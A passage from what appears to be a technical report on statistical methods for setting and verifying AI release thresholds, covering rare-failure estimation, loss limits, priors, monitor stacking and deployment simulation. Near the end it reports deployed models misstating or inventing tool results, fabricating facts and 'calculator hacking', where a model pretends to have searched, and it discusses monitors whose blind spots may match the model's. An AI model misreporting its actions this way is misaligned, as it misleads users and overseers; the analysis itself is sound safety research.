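where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Kaur's example has groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 3.4. A set of 30,000 prompts would then be worth about 8,800 independent ones, and a clean result would bound the harm rate at about 1 in 2,900 instead of 1 in 10,000.

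Kaur describes this as an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group of prompts has its own harm rate drawn from a common distribution. For the same 30,000 prompts, that model gives an upper bound on the harm rate of about 1 in 4,900. This is lower than the bound calculated from the design effect, but still about twice the bound for independent prompts.

Sampling several responses to each prompt causes similar confusion. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response worse than a fixed refusal, as Kaur recounts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of them were harmful. The data support a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to at least one such response in five samples. The risk to users depends instead on the share of responses that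 are harmful, which nobody can calculate from what Anthropic published.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, further clean tests can eventually reduce their confidence in a bound on the failure rate. This is because a long run of clean tests could come from a very reliable system or from tests that merely repeat one another, and further clean tests can make repetition the more likely explanation. This can't happen if the system might be free of faults, as in the example of a simple reactor protection system that the assessor is 70% sure has none. Nobody could say that a large language model might be free of faults, so an AI regulator should want evidence that the prompts differ in ways that matter, as well as a larger number of them.

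With 30,000 tests, another model usually judges whether each response was harmful. If this judge misses one harmful response in five, the company needs about 37,400 clean tests instead of 29,956. If it also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses, it will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 tests, and a clean result becomes practically impossible unless people check what it flags. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a test that allows for both kinds of error. The researchers measure the judge's error rates on a small set of responses that people have labelled, then set a stricter pass mark to limit the chance of certifying an unsafe model to, say, 5%. The mark has to be stricter when they have fewer labelled responses. A very safe model can pass even with a mediocre judge, but one close to the threshold needs a good judge.

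### Sampling towards failures

By the rule of three, supporting a claim that a harm rate is below 1 in a million takes about three million independent tests with no failures. One way researchers have tried to estimate such low rates without waiting for rare failures is to make failures more common during testing, then correct the estimate for the increase.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful response to a single prompt, to which a model can respond differently each time. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful responses much more often. They sample from the unsafe version and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If a certain harmful response has a probability of 10% in the unsafe version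 and 1 in 10,000 in the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a harmful response. This method, called importance sampling, can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling at that probability, 500 samples would contain no harmful responses about 95% of the time.

The method relies on the unsafe version producing every kind of harmful response that the original can produce. If the original has a failure that the unsafe version almost never shows, the estimate will usually leave it out. Testers also need access to the model's internals. Each estimate gives the probability of a harmful response to one prompt, so testers must repeat the work over many prompts to estimate a harm rate.

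Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompts instead, and need only the model's responses. Their method, RARETRAP, first turns lists of random numbers into prompts with the help of a second, smaller model. It then works in stages:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts and score each response for severity.
2. Keep the most severe 10%.
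3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and accept a change only if the response stays at least as severe as the cut-off. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat from step 2 until at least 10% of the responses reach the target severity.

Each completed stage represents a probability of one tenth. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a response of 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The successive cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. This estimate took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number of prompts would have found one or two such responses.

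Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two proprietary ones for excessively long responses, and also tested the open-weight models for endless repetition. In four configurations they also estimated the probability by ordinary sampling, and the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from that sampling each time. They don't claim accuracy for probabilities much smaller than the ones they checked.

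A larger difficulty is that the estimated probability depends on how the prompts are generated. When Eshra and colleagues changed the small model that generates the prompts, the estimates for the same target model shifted by up to two orders of magnitude. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of endless repetition was 5% with one prompt generator and 0.09% with another. They therefore present their results as measures for comparing models on a common set of prompts, not as rates to expect in use. RARETRAP also needs a graded measure of severity, so that moderately bad responses can lead the search to worse ones. Response length is graded in this way, but deleting a user's files may not be, so a regulator would have to find some measure of how close the model came to doing it.

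### Extrapolating from near misses

Other methods never observe the rare failure. They measure how near the model comes to failing and assume that the pattern continues.

A prompt that gets a refusal on one attempt may get a harmful response on another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the share of its responses that show the behaviour being tested for. This probability is tiny for most prompts, and much of the risk comes from the few prompts where it is highest. They forecast the highest elicitation probability that will occur when users send many more prompts than the testers did.

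Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

In a simplified version with two points, suppose that the largest elicitation probability among 1,000 test prompts is 1 in 100,000, and the tenth largest is 1 in a million. The first represents the top 1 in 1,000 prompts and the second the top 1 in 100. As the share of prompts becomes ten times smaller, the size of the probability's exponent shrinks from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. Two more steps bring it to 4.17 and then 3.47, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 3,000. If the largest observed value had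 been 2 in 100,000, the forecast would have been about four times as high. The real method fits ten points and its forecasts vary less, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it remains sensitive to which prompts are in the test set.

To check their forecasts, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, on four Anthropic models. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

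Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the two figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were quite good but some were useless, and a regulator couldn't tell in advance which kind it had. The results were better in a smaller experiment that counted any response containing a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the time the forecasts correctly predicted when some prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

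The extrapolation works only if the ten highest scores already lie in the part of the tail where the line is straight. If the test set lacks a rare type of prompt that works differently, the line will not reflect it. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. They checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 tests to a billion requests would span six.

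In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage regulatory certificate that uses extrapolation. A public authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies, such as photographs with a certain amount of glare. They insist that this is a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, and that engineers should not make it. The developer then has to show with a statistical test that an upper bound on the failure rate is no higher than the acceptable probability.

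For the test, the developer makes many small random changes to an input that the model classifies correctly, and records after each change how confident the model is in the most plausible wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, the fitted curve gives the probability that a score crosses the failure threshold. The developer repeats this for many inputs, averages the probabilities and adds a margin for sampling error.

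The fitted curve can produce extremely small probabilities. If the scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure requires a score of 0.40, which is six standard deviations above the mean, the normal curve gives a failure probability of 1 in a billion. A few hundred scores would be enough to fit the curve, although none would come anywhere near 0.40. But a Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom has a similar shape in the middle, and with the same mean and standard deviation it gives a probability of 1 in 38,000. A few hundred scores may not be enough to tell the two curves apart.

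Levy and Perl cite experiments in which the estimates came close to the exact answer. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, they were within 1%. In two cases where a language model was tested with random typing errors, the method estimated that the model would withstand 94.44% and 93.94% of the changes. The true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%, which means failure rates of around 6%. The larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is 17 times a threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the experiment can't show that the method works for rare failures.

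Levy and Perl calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can be from its true value, which they admit is very conservative. For the margin alone to be as small as 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the developer would need about 150 million inputs, whereas simple counting needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Their case study, an automatic braking system for cars, uses a limit of 1 in a billion. A margin that small would take more than two billion billion images at 99% confidence. The case study sets out the procedure but contains no measurements from a real system.

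For language models, the scores often fail the check for a normal distribution even after the transformation. When they fail, Levy and Perl accept that the method can't support a formal certificate. They suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores pass, for example by replacing words with near-synonyms instead of adding typing errors. Even then, the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because the method treats failures as random accidents.

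## Turning a limit on loss probability into a release threshold

Once the tests are finished, the regulator has a posterior for the harm rate, and the release rule

P(θ > τ | tests) ≤ δ

is a chance constraint on that rate. The number of people who will use the model plays no part in it, and neither does the cost of a failure.

A VaR rule limits the loss instead. Suppose that every unacceptable action costs $1 million and the regulator sets ℓ at $10 million for the first million uses. The loss is above ℓ when more than ten uses go wrong. If K is the number of unacceptable actions in N uses, and k is the largest number that keeps the loss within ℓ, the rule becomes

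P(K > k | tests) ≤ α.

To calculate this, the regulator finds the probability of more than k failures at each possible harm rate and averages the results, using the posterior p(θ | tests) as the weights:

P(K > k | tests) = ∫ P(K > k | θ) p(θ | tests) dθ.

The release rule therefore nests the harm rate, which is a probability, inside a second probability that expresses uncertainty about that rate. The VaR rule combines the two into one predictive probability by averaging the harm rate over that uncertainty.

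### Why the two rules disagree

This example compares a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and an allowed doubt of 5% with a VaR rule that limits the probability of even one unacceptable action to 5%.

| Regulator's belief after the tests | Number of uses | Release rule | VaR rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that the rate is 1 in 20,000 | 1,000,000 | Pass (doubt is zero) | Fail (probability is almost 100%) |
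| 96% sure of a zero rate, 4% of 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | Pass (4%) | Pass (4%) |
| 90% sure of a zero rate, 10% of 1 in 5,000 | 100 | Fail (10%) | Pass (0.2%) |

The first model meets the release rule, but over a million uses it will fail about 50 times. The third model doesn't meet the release rule because its safety is too doubtful, but so few people will use it that a failure is unlikely. A model can therefore meet either rule without meeting the other.

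The probability can also range over the data that a developer uses to choose the model. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, ask the designer of a learning algorithm to guarantee that

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, a is the algorithm, a(D) is whatever the algorithm produces from those data, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with anything above zero being too much. If g is the harm rate minus τ, the algorithm must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of producing a model that meets the threshold. This constraint is nested too, because the harm rate is an average over future uses. Thomas and colleagues contrast it with the chance constraints of Charnes and Cooper, which require the user to know the distribution that the data come from. Their own algorithms replace that knowledge with statistical tests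 on the data.

In one of their experiments, an algorithm adjusted the insulin doses of a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The measure g was the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the existing treatment. The algorithm changed the treatment only when the data supported the change with enough confidence. In 200 trials, it never chose a treatment that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

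The guarantee applies to the algorithm, not to any single model it produces. If the algorithm changes the treatment in only 5% of datasets, every one of those changes could be harmful and a guarantee with a δ of 5% would still hold. The same problem arises when a regulator relies on an upper confidence bound. Suppose that companies submit 1,000 models, of which 900 have a harm rate just above 1 in 10,000 and 100 have a rate of 1 in a million, and the regulator releases any model that completes 29,956 tests without a failure. About 45 of the bad models and 97 of the good ones pass. This is consistent with the guarantee that no more than 5% of bad models pass, but 32% of the released models are bad. The release rule with an allowed doubt of 5% would not permit such a high share if the regulator's prior reflected the mix of models that companies submit.

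*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the probability that an individual output is unsafe, given a safety classifier's result for that output. The framework uses a separate set of labelled examples to measure how reliable the classifier is. The paper's example limit is harmful responses in less than 1% of cases. The total can still be large, since a chatbot that just met this limit could produce about 10,000 harmful responses in a million uses.

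### The translation when the harm rate is known

If θ is known and the uses are independent, the probability of at least one unacceptable action in N uses is 1 − (1 − θ)^N. Keeping it at or below α requires

θ ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N) ≈ α/N.

The approximation is good when α is small. For a limit of 1% over a million uses, the harm rate can be at most about 1 in 100 million, which is 10,000 times stricter than the threshold of 1 in 10,000. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would reach the 1% limit after about 100 uses.

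Engineers already set requirements in this way. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. This limit is less strict than it looks because it applies to so many flight-hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. That implies about 100 million flight-hours, so the hourly limit is α/N, where α is 10% and N is the number of flight-hours. Littlewood and Strigini don't consider the limit unreasonable, since the system is likely to be one of many safety-critical systems on the aircraft.

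A loss limit that tolerates some failures allows a higher harm rate. The probability of more than k failures rises with θ, so for a given N and α, each k corresponds to one highest acceptable rate. If ten failures in a million uses are tolerable, that rate is about 1 in 210,000, and if 100 are, it is about 1 in 12,600. Conversely, for a model with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of more than 124 failures in a million uses is just under 1%. A release threshold of 1 in 10,000 would therefore be practically the same rule as a VaR limit of 124 failures if θ were known, and the two differ only because it isn't.

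Developers often use a simpler calculation, multiplying an estimated failure rate by the expected number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this with rates measured on 90 prompts and 9,000 responses per model. This gives the expected number of failures but doesn't show how many there might be in a bad case. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of responses, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. Over a million similar uses, these rates mean 61,000 incoherent responses from GPT-OSS and 141,000 failures to refuse from Gemma. How the two models compare depends on whether the regulator lists gibberish as unacceptable.

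### The translation when the harm rate is unknown

Suppose the regulator starts with a flat prior and the company runs n tests without a failure. Under a flat prior, the probability that m uses in a row all go well is

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^m dθ = 1/(m + 1).

The probability that the next N uses all go well, given that n tests already have, is the probability of n + N good results divided by the probability of n good results. This is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1), so

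P(at least one unacceptable action in N uses | n clean tests) = N/(n + N + 1).

With a flat prior, 29,955 clean tests are enough to make the regulator 95% sure that the harm rate is at or below 1 in 10,000. (This is one test fewer than the upper confidence bound requires, because a flat prior has the same effect as one extra clean test.) The model passes the release rule with an allowed doubt of 5%. But the predictive probability of at least one unacceptable action in a million uses is

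1,000,000 / 1,029,956 = 97%.

To bring the probability of a failure down to 1%, n + 1 has to be 99 times N, so the company would need about 99 clean tests for every planned use, or 99 million tests for a million uses. With the 29,955 tests that satisfied the release rule, it could allow only 302 uses before the probability passed 1%.

Littlewood and Strigini derived the same kind of result for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer has no other knowledge of it, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t + t₀). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years for a single copy, before giving it an even chance of running for a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the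 prior behind this result is "rather unrealistic", but they use it to show how little a long run without failures can establish by itself.

The requirement is less strict if the loss limit tolerates some failures. The table shows the requirement for a million uses, with at most a 1% probability of exceeding the tolerated number.

| Failures tolerated | Highest acceptable rate, if known | Clean tests needed with a flat prior |
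|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 99 million |
| 1 | 1 in 6.7 million | 9 million |
| 10 | 1 in 210,000 | 520,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 12,600 | 47,000 |

A company that can automate its tests could manage the testing in the last row and perhaps the one above it. Testing alone can support a VaR limit for failures that society can tolerate a hundred times in a million uses, such as deleted files, but not for failures where even one would be too many.

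### How the prior decides

Now suppose that the regulator gives a 50% probability to a harm rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates, as before. A model with a zero rate is certain to complete n tests without a failure, whereas under the flat part of the prior the probability of doing so is 1/(n + 1). After n clean tests, the probability that the rate isn't zero has therefore fallen from 1/2 to 1/(n + 2), and the predictive probability of a failure is

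[1/(n + 2)] × [N/(n + N + 1)].

For the same 29,955 tests and a million uses, this is about 0.003%, compared with 97% under the flat prior. The two answers differ by a factor of almost 30,000, even though the test results are identical. Reaching 1% takes 98 tests instead of 99 million.

A prior probability far below 50% that the model is perfect would also reverse the decision. After 29,955 clean tests, a regulator who initially gave a zero rate a probability of only about 0.3% would already be under the 1% limit.

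Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, consider this kind of prior for conventional software. They describe a theory of certification in which assurance work, such as following a standard, raises the assessor's confidence that a program has no faults. Because a program without faults never fails, that confidence is a lower bound on the probability that the program survives any number of uses. They propose experiments to test the theory.

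A zero rate is much harder to defend for a large language model, but replacing it with a very low rate doesn't remove the problem. In the first row of the table, the regulator's prior is flat. In the other rows, the regulator puts half of the prior on a single rate and spreads the rest evenly.

| Prior | Doubt that θ is at or below 1 in 10,000 | Probability of a failure in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
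| Flat | 5% | 97% |
| Half on 1 in 10 million | 0.0002% | 9.5% |
| Half on 1 in a billion | 0.0002% | 0.1% |
| Half on zero | 0.0002% | 0.003% |

All four regulators would release the model under the nested rule, but only the last two would under a VaR rule with a 1% limit. More tests on this scale could not settle the dispute between the second and the third. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10 million completes 29,955 tests without a failure 99.7% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in a billion does so 99.997% of the time. A clean result therefore does little to show which rate is correct, and whether the model complies with a limit this strict depends on the prior.

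The 1993 paper makes the same point without a flat prior or a zero rate. An observer has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another million. Littlewood and Strigini ask what the observer must have believed beforehand. In their first example, the observer already had to give the program a 45.8% chance of running for a million hours, so the 1,000 hours of testing raised that chance by only 4.2 percentage points. In their second example, the initial chance had to be 49.9%.

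A strong prior is legitimate if there are good reasons for it, and the obvious reason is a developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence a record can justify. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous applications, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 92% after ten successes and 99% after 98 successes. Success here means that the product achieved the extremely low failure rate, which nobody can know until it has been in use for a very long time. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini could find no convincing measure of similarity for software. An AI company that changes its architecture, training data and tools with every generation would have particularly weak grounds for treating its last ten models as evidence about the next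 one.

Safety regulators in other industries have dealt with this by relying less on tests as proof. Littlewood and Strigini report that the guidelines for certifying software in civil aircraft left out numerical limits for software errors, because no available method could estimate such low rates with enough confidence, and specified good engineering practice and documentation instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. Any further safety a plant needed had to come from separate mechanisms.

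An AI company could follow the nuclear approach by adding a monitor that blocks unacceptable actions. If the model attempts one in every 10,000 uses and the monitor misses one attempt in 10,000, the combined rate is 1 in 100 million, which is what the 1% limit requires. Both rates are high enough to measure by testing. However, multiplying them is valid only if the monitor catches the model's actual attempts at least as reliably as it caught the attempts in its tests. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A monitor built from a similar language model could easily share the weaknesses of the model it watches.

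### Expected harm and tail limits

The calculations so far treat every unacceptable action as equally severe. Koessler and colleagues write that a risk threshold can account for severity with a single pair of likelihood and severity, such as an expected value, or with several pairs, each setting a maximum likelihood for a different level of severity. They find that regulators use several pairs much more often, at least for deaths.

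Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use expected harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

They calculate this with and without AI and add up the differences across all types of attack. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

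The numbers in this example are invented. Criminals attempt a four-step attack 10,000 times a year, and each step succeeds half of the time if the previous ones did. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At $100,000 per success, the expected harm is $62.5 million a year. A new model raises the success rate of one step to 80%, so the whole attack now succeeds 10% of the time and the expected harm rises to $100 million a year. With public access, the model therefore adds $37.5 million a year. With a factor of 0.2 for restricted access it would add $7.5 million, and with a factor of 3 for a downloadable model it would add $112.5 million.

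This measures something different from the release rule, which counts an unacceptable action whether or not it makes anyone worse off. If a model gives instructions that an attacker could have found in a library, the harm rate goes up but the expected harm hardly changes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a similar product, failure rate × prevalence × severity, for turning benchmark results into risk. Prevalence is needed because benchmarks consist largely of hostile prompts, which most real users don't send.

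The inputs are the weak point of this calculation. Anterola and colleagues describe their success probabilities, attack volumes and release factors as illustrative. They put the annual cost of cybercrime without AI at $500 billion, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number. Like Koessler and colleagues, they want the calculation to inform capability thresholds and not to decide releases.

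An expected-harm threshold and a tail limit can rank the same two models in opposite orders, even when all failures are equally harmful. This can happen when one model's harm rate is known to be exactly 1 in 10,000, and the other's is estimated from a flat prior and 29,955 tests without a failure.

| Failures in a million uses | Rate known to be 1 in 10,000 | 29,955 clean tests, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
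| Expected number | 100 | 33 |
| Number exceeded with probability 1% | 124 | 156 |

The tested model is probably much better than the other one, so its expected number of failures is lower. But there is a 5% chance that it is worse than the threshold, which makes very high numbers of failures more likely. A cap of 50 on the expected number would allow only the tested model, while a VaR limit of 130 would allow only the model with the known rate. Treating the posterior's average rate as known would put the tested model's 1% figure at about 48 instead of 156, because it would wrongly treat future uses as independent. They all share the same unknown rate, so they tend to go well or badly together.

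A limit on expected harm would fix one fault of the VaR rule. In the earlier example, the VaR limit rejected a 2% chance of losing $10 million and allowed a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion. A $1 million cap on expected loss would reverse both decisions. But such a cap treats a certain loss of $1 million as equal to a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion, and a society that can easily absorb the first may not want to risk the second.

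Anterola and colleagues compare their estimates of expected harm with California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident. Expected harm is instead an annual total across all incidents. If AI helped criminals carry out 100,000 extra frauds in a year, costing $10,000 each, the total would be $1 billion, but no single incident would come close to the legal threshold.

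The several pairs that Koessler and colleagues describe avoid both faults. Regulators often draw them as a curve that gives, for each number of deaths, the highest acceptable frequency of accidents with at least that many. Each point on the curve is a separate chance constraint. In money, a regulator might require that

- P(loss > $5 million) ≤ 1%,
- P(loss > $50 million) ≤ 0.1%, and
- P(loss > $500 million) ≤ 0.01%.

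The model with a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion meets the first requirement but not the other two. The drawback is that each additional requirement sets a stricter probability limit, which tests can't show a model meets without relying on the prior. Limiting expected harm instead would also depend on the prior. If half of the prior is on a failure rate of zero, the tested model's expected number of failures in a million uses falls from 33 to 0.001.

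### Dividing a failure budget

A regulator who limits the total probability of failure to α must also divide α among the kinds of harm and the time periods. If the separate limits add up to α, the total stays within α whether or not the failures are related, as with the two products in the earlier example.

For instance, a regulator might accept up to 100 deleted files in a million uses but no instructions for making a weapon, and want a probability of at least 99% that both limits hold. It can split the remaining 1% equally, allowing a 0.5% chance of exceeding each limit. If the rates are known, the model may then delete files in at most about 1 in 13,000 uses and give weapon instructions in at most 1 in 200 million. A developer can no longer meet the threshold by cutting file deletions alone, as it could when there was only one. The regulator could also give weapon instructions a smaller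 share of the 1%, which would lower their maximum rate further and barely raise the one for file deletions.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use the same arithmetic for a system that monitors an AI model while it is in use and intervenes when the risk seems too high. They set a maximum level of risk for each of three sources: the model's data, its hardware and the model itself. The probability that all three stay within their limits at all T future time steps must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is the total failure budget. The simplest way to divide this budget is equally, with δ/(3T) for each source at each step. The constraint is nested, like the release rule, because it limits the probability that a level of risk is too high.

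With a budget of 1%, three sources and daily steps for a year, each share is 1% divided by 1,095, or about 1 in 110,000. Banerjee and Raju prove that the total stays within the budget if the monitor's estimates are calibrated, meaning that they understate the true probabilities by no more than a known error. The monitor must subtract this error from each share, so an error of more than 1 in 110,000 would use up the whole share. By the rule of three, checking such a small probability directly would take about 330,000 independent observations without a violation, which one system with three sources would need about 300 years to produce. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that calibration has to be established for each system. Their theorem gives a way to divide a budget, but the estimates it requires are as hard to obtain as the harm rates in the release rule.

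Adding up the shares is also cautious. If the 1,095 events are independent, the true total is only slightly below 1%. If they always happen together, the true total is 1 in 110,000, and the regulator is about 1,000 times stricter than it intended. Failures with a common cause, such as a flaw in the training data that affects the model every day, are closer to the second case.

The regulator must also keep the budget from renewing. A limit of 1% a year allows a 9.6% probability of failure over ten years, if the years are independent. Staged release raises the same problem. Suppose the company with 29,955 clean tests and a flat prior releases its model for 302 uses, which together carry a 1% probability of failure. If all of them go well, the company counts them as further tests, and the formula then allows about 305 more uses at 1%. Each stage is slightly larger than the last, and each meets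 the limit when it begins. Reaching a million uses takes about 352 stages, and the probability of at least one failure is 97%, the same as if the company had released the model for a million uses at once. Staging can reduce the number of failures, because the regulator can withdraw the model after the first one, but only if somebody notices and reports it.

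## Whether failure rates measured in tests hold in deployment

The calculations so far assume that test prompts come from the same mix that users will send, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If either assumption fails, the harm rate in use, θ, can differ from the rate at which the model fails in tests, θ_T. The release rule limits θ, but running more tests only makes the estimate of θ_T more accurate.

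### The missing premise

Suppose that a model fails on one in 50 messages that mix two languages and never fails on other messages. Mixed-language messages make up 5% of real use but only one in a million test prompts. The harm rate in use is therefore 1 in 1,000, ten times the threshold of 1 in 10,000. The company still has a 99.9% chance of completing 29,956 tests without a failure, and its upper confidence bound of 1 in 10,000 is correct for the test prompts.

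Kaur makes the general point that failures may occur only on inputs that are almost absent from the tests but make up nearly all of real use. A system could then show no failures in testing and still cause harm close to 100% of the time in deployment. Any conclusion about deployment therefore also needs an assumption about how the test inputs relate to those in real use.

One such premise limits how much the mixes differ. If no input is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, and the model responds to it in the same way in both, then

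θ ≤ c × θ_T.

If c is 20, an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate in tests becomes 1 in 500 in deployment. In the two-language example c is 50,000, which makes the bound useless because it is greater than 1. A developer can compare how common known kinds of input are in tests and in deployment, but the dangerous inputs may be of kinds nobody thought to look for.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. On a measure of shared wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real messages. So the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

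### Replaying real conversations

Developers can narrow the gap by taking their test inputs from use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
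2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then fix the list of categories and the instructions for the model that grades them.
4. Use the share of replies in each category as the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, it forecast the rates of 20 categories of behavior. Eleven were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were forms of deception or shortcuts, such as inventing a tool's output.

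Williams and colleagues registered two sets of blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, the first before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered the second set on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Across these three releases, the forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are rare in every model. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

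Predicting which failure rates will rise and which will fall is a harder test of the simulation. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among comparable categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing tests in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the existing tests' six misses were for extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the tests showed no change, although the rate in deployment had risen 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

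But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. The simulation was right in 20 of the 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, and the existing tests were right in 16.

On average, the simulation also forecast no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the counts they later observed. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories. It did so in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a regulator most needs a forecast.

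The table gives five of the GPT-5.4 categories, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate | Realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

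In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

If a regulator had applied a threshold of 1 in 10,000 to each of the 20 categories, relying on the simulation would have led to three wrong decisions. The regulator would have passed calculator hacking and sexual content involving minors, and failed a category whose rate turned out to be below the threshold. Assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same would also have led to three wrong decisions, but only one wrongful pass.

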